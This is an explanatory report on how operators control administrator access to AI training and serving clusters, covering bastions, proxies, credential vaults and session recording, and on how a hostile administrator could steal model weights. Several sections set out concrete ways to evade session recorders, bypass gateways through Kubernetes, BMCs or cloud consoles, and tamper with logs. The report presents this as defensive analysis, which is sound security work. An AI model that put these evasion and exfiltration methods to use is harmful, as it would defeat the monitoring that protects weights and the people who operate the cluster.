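# Administrator Access to AI Clusters: Bastions, Just-in-Time Grants and How They Hold Up Against a Hostile Administrator

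## What administrators can reach on an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of servers, often thousands of them, joined by a fast network so that they can work together on a single job, either training an AI model or running a finished one for users. Each server, or node, typically has eight graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. RAND (2024) explains that weights are attractive to thieves because building a frontier model takes data, research and a great deal of computing (GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train), while someone who already has the weights needs little more than the hardware to run them.

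Clusters also break often, and the engineers who repair them, usually called site reliability engineers or SREs, have traditionally had root access, which is full control of a machine's operating system, including the memory and files of every program on it. An engineer who logs in to find out why a network card failed can therefore also reach the weights during that session. Companies have tried to reduce this exposure with a succession of controls, including hardened gateway servers, session recording, permissions that expire automatically, and servers that allow no login at all. How well each control works depends on how many ways there are to get into the cluster.

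### The layers that need an administrator

Privileged access means any access that can change or bypass the controls on a system. Root on a node is the most familiar kind. The node almost always runs Linux, where the training program runs as an ordinary user and root has authority over every other user.

AI clusters use a control plane to start jobs across many nodes. On many clusters this is Kubernetes, which starts and supervises containers (packaged programs); on others it is Slurm, a job queue that comes from scientific computing. Both need enough privilege on every node to start and stop programs there. Someone with full administrative rights in Kubernetes can usually start a container that has access to a node's own files and devices, which gives them the equivalent of root without logging in to the node. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to Google's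 hosted Kubernetes service, therefore treats shell access to containers, remote login to nodes and node-level debugging as one problem, and advises customers to strictly restrict all three.

Storage is a separate route to the model's weights. A training program periodically saves its state in files called checkpoints, so that a crash erases only the work since the last one. Reflection, a company that releases its model for anyone to download, reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it saved 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps in the main training run and 14.5 terabytes every two steps in a later phase. A full checkpoint contains the weights, so an administrator of the storage system may not need to touch a GPU to get them.

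Many clusters run on rented machines, where the cloud account is a separate layer of access. Its administrators can create servers, copy disks and change other people's permissions. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes work by an IBM team that attacks clients' systems at their request, and shows that even read-only permissions in a cloud account were enough to copy a stored model. The customer's virtual machines run on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones. The provider's staff administer it, and anyone who controls it can access the memory of every virtual machine on the server unless the hardware encrypts that memory.

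The last layer is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer inside most servers with its own processor and network connection. It runs independently of the operating system, according to joint guidance from the US agencies NSA and CISA (NSA, 2023), and keeps working when the server is shut down. Administrators depend on it because a crashed machine may be in a locked hall several hundred kilometres away. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* lists a remote console, power control, firmware updates and user management among its functions on a current AI server. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) said that a single login gives access to the server's keyboard and screen, boot media, power and firmware.

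That is enough to take over the operating system from below. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own attack team examined firmware common in data-center servers and went from control of the BMC to a command line on the host without host credentials. This is why NVIDIA, in its deployment guide for B200 clusters, connects the BMCs to an out-of-band network, separate from the compute network. The separation helps only if the operator guards the management network as closely as the nodes.

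### What the work consists of

In a 21.9-day training run on 6,144 GPUs, Reflection's engineers counted 103 recoveries, or about five a day excluding time when the cluster was used for other purposes. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first resumed step, but the job then needed most of an hour to regain its speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists power faults, broken links between GPUs, memory errors, slow storage and login credentials that expired mid-run. Because of a software bug, failed network cards produced no error, and the job hung until a timer killed it.

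One weak machine can slow a whole training job, because the servers exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on 504 GPUs, describes nodes that operators repeatedly excluded because they still worked but had become slow. The operators had no measurement of speed at each step, so they noticed the problem only when they compared sessions. Larger jobs are more likely to include a faulty node. If a fraction *p* of the nodes is faulty, a job on *n* nodes has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of including at least one. With one faulty node in a thousand, that chance is 54 percent for a job on 768 nodes (6,144 GPUs at eight to a node). The research clusters in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) therefore run periodic health checks on every node and withhold jobs from those that fail.

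Repair follows fairly standard steps. A person or program first cordons the node, which means removing it from scheduling and flagging it for repair. On the clusters in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), ordinary users could do this too, which spread the work of spotting bad machines. Engineers then drain the node by moving its jobs elsewhere or letting them finish. *Guard* (2026) then describes a series of increasingly invasive recovery steps, with a health check after each. At Reflection, these ran from a reboot through a power cycle to handing the machine over to the vendor, and a repaired node had to pass an acceptance test of two hours or more before it returned to service. New machines also have to be set up, and Cisco's guide (2026) to doing this for one GPU server goes from the BMC and firmware to the operating system and GPU software.

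Cordoning takes only a permission in the scheduler, but much of the other work has required root because of how Linux works. The GPU driver is part of the operating system's core, so only root can replace it. Resetting a GPU or writing new firmware requires direct control of hardware, which Linux denies to ordinary users. A stalled run is harder still, because the engineer may have to attach a debugger to the training program to see what it is waiting for. This normally takes root, since the program belongs to another user. The debugger reads the program's memory, which may hold the weights.

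People do less of this by hand than they used to. Of 99 failures that Reflection recorded in a later phase of training, software resolved 89, and engineers had to restore service themselves in two. In seven others, something interrupted the automatic recovery, and the record is unclear for one. Two people were still on call at all times, in 24-hour shifts. A service that can reboot any node in the fleet is itself a privileged account, so automation does not eliminate privileged access.

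### Why root reaches the weights

Encryption on disk protects a file only while nobody is using it. When a program that serves a model starts up, it fetches the encrypted file, gets the key from a key-management service, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of the server and its GPUs. It must decrypt them because ordinary GPU arithmetic needs the plain numbers. The decrypted weights then sit in memory that the operating system manages. Root controls the operating system, so it can read them there. Root can also use the program's identity to request the file and the key, or replace the program with an altered one.

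Training puts copies of the weights in many places. To save a checkpoint without stopping work, Reflection's software copied the contents of GPU memory into ordinary server memory shared with a separate process, which wrote the files. In the later phase, the serving machines took each new version of the weights directly from the trainer's memory and relayed it to one another, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The weights therefore passed in usable form through many nodes, and somebody may have had root on any of them.

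Google sells nodes whose hardware encrypts memory while the model runs. This can protect the weights from a compromised hypervisor or the cloud provider's own staff, but Google Cloud warns that it does not protect them from authorized users with node-level access. The encryption protects the virtual machine from outside access, and the customer's root user is already inside it.

Operators often split a large model across several nodes, so an administrator with root on one node can reach only part of it, though the same account will normally give access to the neighbouring nodes too. An administrator who can read the weights must still get them out of the building. The size of the weights makes this harder, but less so than the checkpoint figures suggest, because a checkpoint holds much that a thief doesn't need. RAND advises defenders to assume that a copy at four bits per weight would still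 perform well. For Beam, with 501.3 billion weights, such a copy would be about 250 gigabytes. RAND suggests capping the total output from machines that hold weights, for instance at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, but this works against an administrator only if that administrator cannot lift the cap.

In a stricter recommendation, RAND says that even authorized users should have no direct read access to weights, since such access "enables trivial copying". RAND concedes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, break this rule. Some server designs try to use hardware to keep root users from reaching the weights, but on an ordinary node it is safest to assume that anyone with root can get them.

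### Authentication, authorization and standing privilege

Authentication establishes who is connecting, and authorization determines what that person may do. Either can fail while the other works. For example, checking identities correctly doesn't help if half the company has permission to become root. On Google's service, cloud policies determine who can interact with clusters and nodes, and a second set of rules within Kubernetes determines what each person may do inside a cluster. On a single Linux server, authorization can be as simple as a short list of the users who may act as root.

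Administrators usually authenticate to Linux servers by public-key login over SSH, the standard protocol for remote command-line sessions. The administrator generates a private key, which stays on a laptop or hardware token, and a matching public key, which goes into a list on each server. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. At login, the laptop and server set up an encrypted session with a fresh identifier. The laptop or token uses the private key to sign a message containing this identifier, and the server checks the signature against the public keys on its list. The private key never crosses the network, and an eavesdropper cannot reuse an old signature because the next session has a different identifier.

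This is much better than a password, but it proves only possession of the key, so a thief who has copied the key file from the laptop can log in as easily as its owner. For access to weights, RAND therefore asks for hardware security keys even at the second of its five security levels, with a new confirmation for every interaction or after a short interval such as 60 seconds. An ordinary SSH key is also static: it has no expiry date, and the server accepts it until someone removes it from the list, even if its owner has changed jobs.

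Standing privilege is privileged access that an account holds all the time, whether or not anybody is using it. Suppose twelve engineers share a rota, with two on call each day. Each is on call one day in six, but if all twelve have standing root access, an attacker could get into the cluster at any hour by compromising any one of their accounts. RAND's third security level, which is designed to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, prohibits persistent access and requires permissions to be renewed periodically. It also allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights.

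### Three ways an administrator account does harm

RAND groups insiders with capable outside criminals because defending against them costs about the same, though it notes that the defenses only partly overlap. AI laboratories have their own definitions of an insider. For judging controls on administrator access, it is more useful to ask who is using the access and what they intend.

An outsider can gain an administrator's access by stealing their password or key, or by taking over their laptop and working through a session they opened. RAND cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, where attackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The intruder may lack the administrator's hardware token, and probably does not know which requests the administrator's colleagues would find odd.

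A dishonest or coerced administrator is the right person on the right laptop, often with a genuine repair to give as the reason. Coerced administrators belong in the same category as dishonest ones because their actions look the same from outside. RAND describes bribery, threats against relatives and the placing of trained candidates in sensitive jobs, and adds that recruitment is easier than most people imagine. The recruiter can pose as anybody and fit the story to the employee's convictions, for example by telling someone who thinks AI is moving too fast that the scheme will slow it down. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

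An honest administrator can also cause harm by mistake, such as by running the right command on the wrong node or opening a storage permission for an afternoon and forgetting to close it. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent, and its examples of misconfiguration include a 2023 case in which Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Someone who has made a mistake has no reason to evade the controls and will usually help undo the damage, but nobody can take back weights that a stranger has already downloaded.

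## Jump hosts, and the identity-aware proxies that followed them

The oldest control on administrator access limits where a connection can come from. In the 1990s, firewall designers used the name "bastion host" for a computer that they exposed to the internet and hardened against attack, mostly by removing every program it didn't need. Administrators logged in to this host and then connected from there to the server they wanted to work on. Engineers now also call a bastion host a jump host or jump box.

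### The rules around a bastion

A bastion achieves little unless the firewall stops administrators from connecting any other way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre still publishes the classic rule set, which denies traffic between zones by default and allows remote logins only from administrators' dedicated workstations to the jump box, and from the jump box to the servers. Ordinary office computers can use business applications on the servers, such as web pages and mail, but can't contact the jump box. On a GPU cluster, each node would accept SSH connections only from the bastion's address, so a thief with a stolen key would have to get onto the bastion before using the key on a node.

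This also makes intruders easier to spot, because a remote-login attempt from an office computer is suspicious in itself. Requiring a second authentication factor is also easier on one machine than on thousands, some of which may not support it. The Australian guidance also recommends that administrators log in to the jump box with an unprivileged account and raise their privileges only when a task needs it.

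A bastion does not make the administrator's laptop safer. *Security architecture anti-patterns*, a 2019 paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls it a common misconception that a jump box can give confidence in what comes from an untrusted device. Malware on a laptop can wait until the administrator has passed both authentication checks, then send commands through the open session. The NCSC recommends administering systems from a device that never natively browses the web or opens external email.

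ETSI's *Privileged Access Workstations* (2025), a European technical standard, makes this advice a requirement and gives a corporate laptop connecting through a jump box as an example of what to avoid. It does suggest putting a jump host between a hardened workstation and a less trusted system, to protect the workstation from the system. A system is less trusted if, for instance, a third party has privileged access to it, as is true of many rented clusters.

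### Agent forwarding and ProxyJump

The administrator's private key is on the laptop, but the second connection starts on the bastion. Agent forwarding lets the administrator make that connection without copying the key to the bastion, where anyone who broke in could steal it. It relies on ssh-agent, a small program on the laptop that holds the key and signs login messages for other programs.

When the administrator connects to the bastion with forwarding turned on, the SSH server there creates a socket, a special file through which programs on the bastion can reach the agent on the laptop. When the administrator then connects from the bastion to a GPU node, the bastion's SSH client sends the login message through the socket to the agent, which signs it on the laptop, so the key never leaves that machine. The signature returns the same way, and the node accepts it.

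Only file permissions protect the agent's socket, and root on the bastion can ignore them. Anyone with root there can start their own connection to any server that accepts the administrator's key and have the laptop sign for it. Miller's *SSH agent restriction*, OpenSSH's own account of the problem, says that an attacker who controls such a host has full use of the keys in the agent, and that attackers exploit this frequently. The access ends when the administrator disconnects, but an attacker needs only a few seconds to log in to a node and leave another key there. Bernat's *Safer SSH agent forwarding* cites a 2019 security incident at the messaging project Matrix as an example. Root can also read the session itself, because the SSH client runs on the bastion.

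With ProxyJump, an option in the SSH client, the laptop makes both logins itself. It logs in to the bastion and has it open an ordinary network connection to the node and relay data. Through that connection, the laptop starts a second SSH session with the node. This session is encrypted from laptop to node, so the bastion can't read the data it relays. No socket on the bastion leads back to the agent. As with any SSH login, the agent's signature is valid only for that one session.

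Someone who controls the bastion can still see which node the administrator contacted and for how long, and can cut the connection. They could also pose as the node. The administrator's laptop guards against this by checking the node's key against a stored copy, but this doesn't work if the administrator accepts an unknown key without verifying it.

The technique predates the ProxyJump option. rra (2022), in *SSH and ProxyJump*, a reader's comment on a Linux news site, describes ProxyJump as basically shorthand for an earlier setting, ProxyCommand, combined with a relay program on the bastion. heipei (2015), in *SSH Agent Forwarding considered harmful*, urged people to use ProxyCommand instead of agent forwarding. Oracle's *Using ProxyJump For Access Through a Jump Host* now calls ProxyJump good security practice.

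OpenSSH has also tried to make forwarding safer. Users can set an agent to require confirmation each time it uses a key, but the pop-up traditionally did not show the destination, so an attacker could time a request to coincide with one the user expected. Since version 8.9, users can restrict a key to named destinations reached through named hosts. Miller warns that someone who controls one of those hosts can still use the key for whatever the user has permitted through that host. On a cluster, where administrators reach every node through the bastion, an attacker who controls the bastion could use the key to log in to nearly all of the nodes.

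With ProxyJump, however, the bastion can't read the session, so it can't record or filter it either. Some organisations keep the older arrangement for that reason.

### Aurora and BeyondCorp

In 2009 attackers broke into Google and stole intellectual property, in an operation later known as Aurora. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* says the attack led Google to rethink how employees and their devices reached internal applications. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, dates the start of that work to 2010. Until then Google had relied on a virtual private network (VPN), which puts a remote laptop on the company's internal network. Saltonstall describes this as a binary model, in which an employee was either inside the whole network, with all the access that allowed, or locked out.

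Google replaced its privileged internal network with BeyondCorp, which put its corporate applications on the internet behind a gateway that checked every request. Ward and Beyer (2014) argued in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets past a firewall has relatively easy access to everything behind it, and that cloud services and mobile devices were making the boundary harder to defend. Aurora therefore explains when Google started better than it explains why other companies followed, because many of them had moved to the cloud and no longer had a clear network boundary.

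This kind of gateway, an identity-aware proxy, decides whether to allow each connection based on the user's identity, device and permissions instead of network location. The wider approach is called zero trust, which NCSC's *Zero trust architecture design principles* defines as removing inherent trust in the network, assuming the network is hostile, and verifying each request against a policy.

A proxy can be as badly configured as a firewall. In May 2026, NCSC issued guidance on network access products sold as zero trust and warned that many deployments still treat network location as a main sign of trust, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber guidance targets legacy trust in network access*. An administrator who gets through the gateway in such a deployment has much the same broad access as before.

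### One connection, from sign-on to shell

Suppose an engineer needs a command line on a node with a failing network card. They run the company's connection tool, which opens a sign-on page in the browser. The identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts, checks a password and a hardware key and issues a token, which the tool presents to the proxy.

The proxy also has to identify the laptop. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google did this. Each laptop had a certificate and a matching private key, which a thief could not copy if it was stored in a security chip. The laptop proved that it had the key when it opened the encrypted connection, and an inventory supplied the device's last known state. Google trusted no device until the inventory listed it, so someone who stole the master key for issuing device certificates could not create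 a trusted laptop with that key alone.

A separate policy engine then makes the decision. Google's engine read its rules in order, company-wide rules before those for particular services, and applied the first one that matched. When an employee left, Google put the account in a group that an early rule barred from everything. During an attack on a flaw in a browser plug-in, Google added a rule that sent everyone with an out-of-date browser to update instructions, and it took effect across the company within 30 minutes. Under the old approach, Google would have had to change each application separately.

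Next the proxy needs a path to the node, which has no public address. In many products, a program on the node keeps an outbound connection to the proxy open, and the proxy sends the session back through it. The cluster's firewall can then refuse all incoming connections. Amazon's Session Manager works this way. In *The Path to Zero Touch Production*, McCarthy (2024) lists as one advantage of Session Manager that it needs no network setup, and as one drawback that the program must be maintained on each server. That program normally runs as root and takes instructions from the service, so anyone who can give the service orders has considerable power over every node.

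Google's commercial proxy connects inward instead. Google Cloud's *Use IAP for TCP forwarding* tells customers to create a firewall rule that accepts connections from the proxy's block of 4,096 addresses. The engineer needs a role that permits tunnels, and the customer can attach conditions to that role, such as requiring the tunnel to go to the SSH port and the request to meet a defined access level.

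Finally, the engineer's tool wraps the SSH connection in HTTPS, and the proxy unwraps it and forwards it to the node. The node still checks the login itself, ideally against a short-lived certificate, because passing the proxy does not create an account on the node. Google's service disconnects a session after an hour of inactivity. A busy session can last much longer, and a proxy that checks only when a connection opens will leave it running even if the company has since blocked the engineer's account. To cut off access, the operator has to end open sessions as well as change the access rule.

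### Relaying a session or decrypting it

The proxy that Cittadini and colleagues describe decrypts web traffic but not SSH. It reads each web request, removes the user's credential so that the application can't reuse it, and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection. SSH stays encrypted from end to end inside its wrapper, so the proxy can't read the data it forwards. Some other gateways decrypt SSH too, by ending the engineer's session at the gateway and opening their own session with the node.

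| | Gateway that relays SSH | Gateway that decrypts SSH |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | User, device, destination, duration and amount of data | The same, plus commands, output and file contents |
| What it can block | Whole connections, including ones that carry too much data | Individual commands and file transfers as well |
| Who logs in to the node | The engineer | The gateway, on the engineer's behalf |
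| What an intruder on it gains | A network route to the nodes | Live sessions, and logins to every node that trusts it |

An organisation that wants evidence against a dishonest administrator has good reason to decrypt sessions, since a relay can record that someone spent an hour on a node but not what they did there. Blocking commands is less reliable than recording them, because a filter that looks for the name of a file-copying program will miss a renamed copy or a script that does the same job.

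A relay can still help protect weights because it can count and limit data without reading it. Google says that its forwarding service is not intended for bulk transfer and reserves the right to slow down customers who abuse it. A cluster operator could set a much lower limit. At one megabyte per second, a 250-gigabyte compressed copy of a model like Beam would take almost three days to get through the gateway. This limit would not stop a patient thief or copies that leave by another route, but an interactive repair session rarely needs to send out anywhere near that much data.

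Relaying the session at the gateway and recording it on the node provides both benefits if the user doesn't have root. But an administrator with root on the node can turn off the recorder or alter its records before they leave the node.

### Paths that go round the bastion

McCarthy's talk lists about ten ways to get a command line on Amazon's cloud, and a bastion is only one of them. AI clusters usually add more. Most of these routes do not use the SSH port, so a rule about SSH does not affect them.

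Kubernetes has its own remote shell, `kubectl exec`, which starts a program, usually a shell, inside a running container. The request goes over HTTPS to the Kubernetes API server, the cluster's central control service, which passes it to a program on the node. Because no SSH connection is involved, the bastion has no record of it. If the container is serving a model, the new shell runs alongside the decrypted weights. A related command, `kubectl debug`, can add a temporary container to a running workload or start one on a chosen node with the node's own files attached. Closing these routes requires putting the API server behind the gateway and limiting who can use the commands. Teleport's *Secure, Govern, and Operate AI at Engineering Scale*, a marketing page for its access gateway, quotes a customer who says the product let them close their Kubernetes API without locking out engineers or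 automation.

Cloud accounts are a wider gap, because their administrators can copy disks or change firewall rules from the provider's website without connecting to any server. Cloud management interfaces are often reachable from the public internet, according to the trade outlet DIGIT's report on NCSC guidance. NCSC's *Protecting how you administer cloud services* warns that an attacker with a cloud administrator's account can seriously undermine any other protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that enforcing strong authentication on a jump box brings little benefit if other computers can administer the same cloud service.

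Even when a customer limits an engineer's tunnel to one virtual machine, Google Cloud's basic setup instructions also give the engineer an instance administrator role over the whole project. That role allows far more than logging in, including control of other machines and their disks. Google recommends a different login system with its own, narrower roles, but a customer who follows the basic steps could still grant the broader one.

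Google Cloud's *Overview of TCP forwarding* states that turning on the proxy does not automatically block direct requests to a machine. If the machine has a public address, Google's command-line tool connects to that address by default and skips the proxy. *Enabling IAP for TCP Forwarding*, a page in the staff handbook of the software company Sourcegraph, requires engineers to use the proxy for SSH and describes alerts for any SSH service left exposed.

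Baseboard management controllers can offer another way round the bastion, even when they are on a separate network. In one version of this problem, which NCSC calls a management bypass, a company builds several layers of defence for its ordinary traffic but connects the management ports of every layer to a single switch. An intruder who reaches that switch can skip the layers. NCSC recommends a separate bastion for each trust boundary and different credentials for each layer. On an AI cluster, the controllers of the nodes that hold weights would then have their own bastion, and a login for the storage controllers would not work on them.

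Notebook servers are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary applications. A notebook is a web page where a researcher writes code and runs it on a remote machine, and many notebook servers also offer a full command line in the browser. The classic firewall rules let office computers reach web applications on the servers, so they can let notebook traffic through as business traffic. A notebook normally runs with its user's permissions rather than root's, but root isn't needed to read checkpoints if the user already has access to them.

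Official standards have started to cover more of these routes. The May 2026 revision of the UK government's *Privileged user access* standard added AI systems to its scope and extended its controls to administration consoles and orchestration interfaces.

### One entrance or one point of failure

Supporters of a single entrance argue that a company can guard one gateway far better than a thousand servers, because a small team can patch it quickly, watch its logs and change a rule for everyone at once, as Google did with the browser flaw. Critics reply that an attacker then needs to defeat only that gateway. The Australian guidance recommends jump boxes but warns that minor configuration mistakes can turn one into a "security liability", since it has access across the organisation and attackers are likely to target it. McCarthy considers a public bastion definitely better than exposing SSH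 on every server, but points out that its owner still has to race to patch newly found flaws before attackers use them. Several gateway products have had serious flaws of this kind.

Without a gateway, the nodes still share a weakness, because if they all accept connections from the internet, they probably all run the same SSH server, and one flaw in it exposes all of them. The critics' argument is much stronger against gateways that decrypt sessions and log in on users' behalf. An intruder on a gateway that only relays traffic gets a route to the nodes but still needs a credential that a node will accept. Splitting the gateway also limits the damage from a breach. In NCSC's example, a supplier supports one device but connects through a bastion with access to an internal network, so a breach of the supplier or the bastion exposes much more than the device.

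Others think the gateway gets too much attention. In Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026), the industry commentator Soby says designs that rely only on zero-trust network access are "easy to bypass", and that each application should enforce its own rules. Cittadini and colleagues reached a similar view from experience. Their proxy enforced broad company policy and left detailed permissions, such as who could change a particular resource, to the systems behind it. On a cluster, Kubernetes, the storage system and the cloud account therefore each need their own tight permissions, even if every connection to them passes through the proxy.

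A single entrance can also fail without an attack and lock out the engineers who need to repair it. Google designed ways to repair its proxy that did not depend on the proxy. ETSI likewise recommends a backup route for administrators whose normal connection service is down, and says operators should control and monitor this route as emergency access.

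## Credential vaults and the recording of administrator sessions

A gateway controls who can reach a server, but administrators still have to log in to the server itself. In many companies, every administrator used to share a single root password, so the server's log showed only that "root" had logged in, not which person. When an administrator left, the company had to change the password everywhere or hope that person would not use it.

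In the 2000s companies began to buy privileged access management (PAM) systems, which store administrators' credentials and broker and record their sessions. The General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), a guide for US federal agencies, describes a PAM system as an intermediary between the privileged user and the machine.

### How a vault lends out the root password

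The vault is an encrypted store of passwords and keys. An engineer who needs root on a node signs in to the vault, ideally with a hardware key, and asks for that node's root account. The vault checks its rules, logs the engineer's name and shows the password. When the engineer returns the account or the loan expires, the vault connects to the node, sets a new random password and stores it. If only one person can borrow an account at a time, the company knows who was using root at any moment, even though the node's own log shows only "root".

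During the loan, the engineer knows a working password and could use it through another route, such as the node's remote console. Many PAM systems therefore inject the password instead of revealing it. The system opens the connection, enters the password and hands the engineer a logged-in session. The password never reaches the engineer's laptop, so malware there can't steal it but can still misuse the open session.

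A new password doesn't undo what the engineer did as root during the session. The engineer could have created another account or added an SSH key, and could later return without going through the vault. The 2005 *Insider Threat Study*, by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage. It found that 20 percent of the insiders used an unauthorized account they had created. The General Services Administration recommends automated searches for unmanaged privileged accounts, and counts SSH keys among them.

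Vaults are most useful for equipment that accepts nothing better than a password, which includes many baseboard management controllers. A vault can give each of 768 controllers its own password, too many for a team to remember. The General Services Administration calls PAM tools vital for important systems that an agency can't easily modernize, but it repeats a White House warning against using temporary passwords as a general substitute for multi-factor authentication. The vault needs administrator rights on every machine whose password it changes, so an attacker who takes over the vault gains those rights on every machine.

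### Recording at the proxy, in sudo and in the kernel

A PAM gateway that decrypts sessions can also record them. HashiCorp's *Building resiliency into Boundary session recording* describes a gateway that stores the exact stream of bytes in a terminal session, which a reviewer can play back. The recorder runs on a machine that the engineer doesn't control, so even an engineer with root on the node can't turn it off, though the gateway's own administrators can.

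A terminal recording shows what appeared on the screen, which may not be what ran. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* lists three ways to exploit this. An engineer can encode a command so that the screen shows only a meaningless string, run an uploaded script so that only its output appears, or turn off terminal echo, which displays characters as someone types them. Recording keystrokes captures what is typed with echo off, but that includes passwords. SIMP's *Session Audit*, part of the manual for a set of Linux security tools, explains that its two keystroke recorders stop whenever echo is off to avoid capturing passwords.

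The recorder can also be part of sudo, the program most Linux administrators use to run commands as root. Sudo normally logs one line for each command, with the name of the person who ran it. If that command opens a root shell, the log traditionally has only that one line for the whole session. Since version 1.9.8, sudo can also log each program started from the shell (Sudo, 2022). It still misses commands built into the shell and commands run from programs that don't load shared libraries.

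Sudo can also record the terminal, which shows the shell's built-in commands and work in a full-screen file manager, where someone can delete files without typing a command. The terminal recording doesn't show programs that the shell starts automatically when it opens, so the Sudo project advises keeping both kinds of record. A shell opened through Kubernetes or a management controller normally doesn't involve sudo, so it appears in neither record.

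Anyone with full root access can change sudo's settings or replace the program. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL*, which covers a similar recorder placed between the terminal and the shell, warns that recordings of root are "not reliable" for this reason. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, the recorder writes by default to a log held in memory, which a reboot erases. Engineers often try a reboot first when a GPU node is faulty, so with those defaults even honest engineers would routinely erase the recordings of their own work.

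The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts every program, so it can log a program regardless of what the screen shows. Linux keeps a record of who originally logged in, even after that person becomes root. The Sudo project provides an audit rule that uses that record to log every program an ordinary user runs as root. Encoding a command doesn't hide it from such a rule, because the shell must decode it before the kernel can start the program. The drawback is that the rule logs many events. In the project's demonstration, opening a root shell generated about two dozen before the administrator typed anything, and the project found it hard to tell two people's sessions apart.

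A newer method, eBPF, attaches small monitoring programs to the kernel. Teleport uses it to log program executions, file access and network connections. To link these events to a person, Teleport puts each SSH session in its own control group, a kernel label that every process started from the session inherits. An engineer can get around this by handing work to a background service, such as the job scheduler, because that service is outside the group.

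Operators also need to check which events they collect. Unless an administrator's role specifies otherwise, Teleport logs programs and network connections but not file access. The log could show that someone ran a Python program without showing that the program opened a checkpoint. Teleport warns that root can disable the monitoring or tamper with the kernel.

The table below compares the three places on some common blind spots. Port forwarding is an SSH feature that carries other network traffic inside the login connection.

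| | Proxy | Sudo | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copied over SSH | Absent from the terminal recording; some proxies log file names separately | Nothing, unless the engineer runs the transfer through sudo | The transfer program, and the file if the operator logs file access |
| Script run as root | What it prints | What it prints, and most programs it starts | Programs it starts, but not each line of the script |
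| Forwarded port | Absent from the terminal recording; the proxy can log or refuse the request | Nothing | Possibly the connection, but not its contents |
| Who can switch recording off | The proxy's administrators | Root on the node | Root on the node |

### Moving the record out of reach

If the record of an administrator's session stays on the node, the administrator effectively controls it. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT found that insiders had tried to hide their identity, their actions or both in 76 percent of the sabotage cases they studied, sometimes by deleting or changing records. Their companion study of government cases also mentions an insider who modified the logs.

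The node therefore has to send each entry to another machine immediately. A nightly copy would give a dishonest administrator all day to edit the file. Since version 1.9, sudo can send events and recordings to a remote server, according to the sudo manual published by Arch Linux. The server's manual page, *sudo_logsrvd(8)*, says it can resume an interrupted transfer. Root can still stop the recorder, but the server keeps everything that arrived before then, probably including the start of the session. A node that stops sending entries while someone is logged in should also trigger an alarm.

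The operator has to decide what happens when the log server is unreachable. *sudo logger*, a small open-source project, blocks sudo when the server is unavailable and freezes an open session if the server doesn't answer within 800 milliseconds. This prevents unrecorded sessions unless somebody with root disables the mechanism. It could also lock out an engineer trying to repair the network, so a cluster that works this way needs an emergency access route.

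Monitored administrators should have no rights on the log server or its storage. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) says that a system administrator must have no control over auditing. For an organization that can afford only one administrator, it suggests giving the logs to a non-technical manager or an outside reviewer. On a rented cluster, the logs should go to a separate cloud account with different administrators, because an administrator of the original account could otherwise delete the storage.

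Append-only storage adds another barrier by allowing new entries but blocking changes and deletions, usually until a set date. This protection depends on separation of duties, since somebody still administers the storage service and could perhaps shorten the retention period or destroy the disks.

Hash chaining makes changes detectable instead of preventing them. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. Each entry in the log gets a value calculated from its own contents and the value before it:

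*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000, that entry's hash no longer matches. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate all 601 hashes from that entry to the end.

A hash chain offers little protection if the intruder can rewrite the whole log, because a computer can recalculate the hashes in well under a second. The operator also has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the intruder can't reach. Any change to the earlier entries will then produce a hash that doesn't match the copy. The intruder can still remove entries added since the last copy, so it helps to make copies often. HashiCorp advertises recordings that a customer can verify cryptographically, but no such check can show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it, so it would not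 detect false events fed to the recorder by someone with root access.

### A hundred hours of recordings a day

If a cluster has 50 administrators who each spend two hours a day in recorded sessions, they produce 100 hours of recordings daily. Watching a random 5 percent takes five hours, most of one person's working day. The Sudo project itself describes watching recordings as "boring, time consuming".

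If a reviewer watches a random 5 percent of recorded sessions, a single session in which someone copies the weights has a 5 percent chance of being reviewed. If the misuse is spread over *k* sessions, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or about 40 percent for ten sessions. It takes 14 sessions to pass 50 percent. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes misuse on sight. That is optimistic, because misuse can look like routine work: an engineer with a stalled training run has a good reason to attach a debugger to a program that holds the weights.

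Choosing sessions by risk is a better use of the five hours. An operator could review every session on the checkpoint servers and any session without a matching repair ticket. Gardner and colleagues suggest comparing administrators' activity with help-desk tickets, and login records with door-badge records. They also report that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving, and recommend reviewing at least the previous 90 days when someone resigns. At two hours per working day, one person's recordings would total nearly 130 hours, so the reviewer needs searchable command logs.

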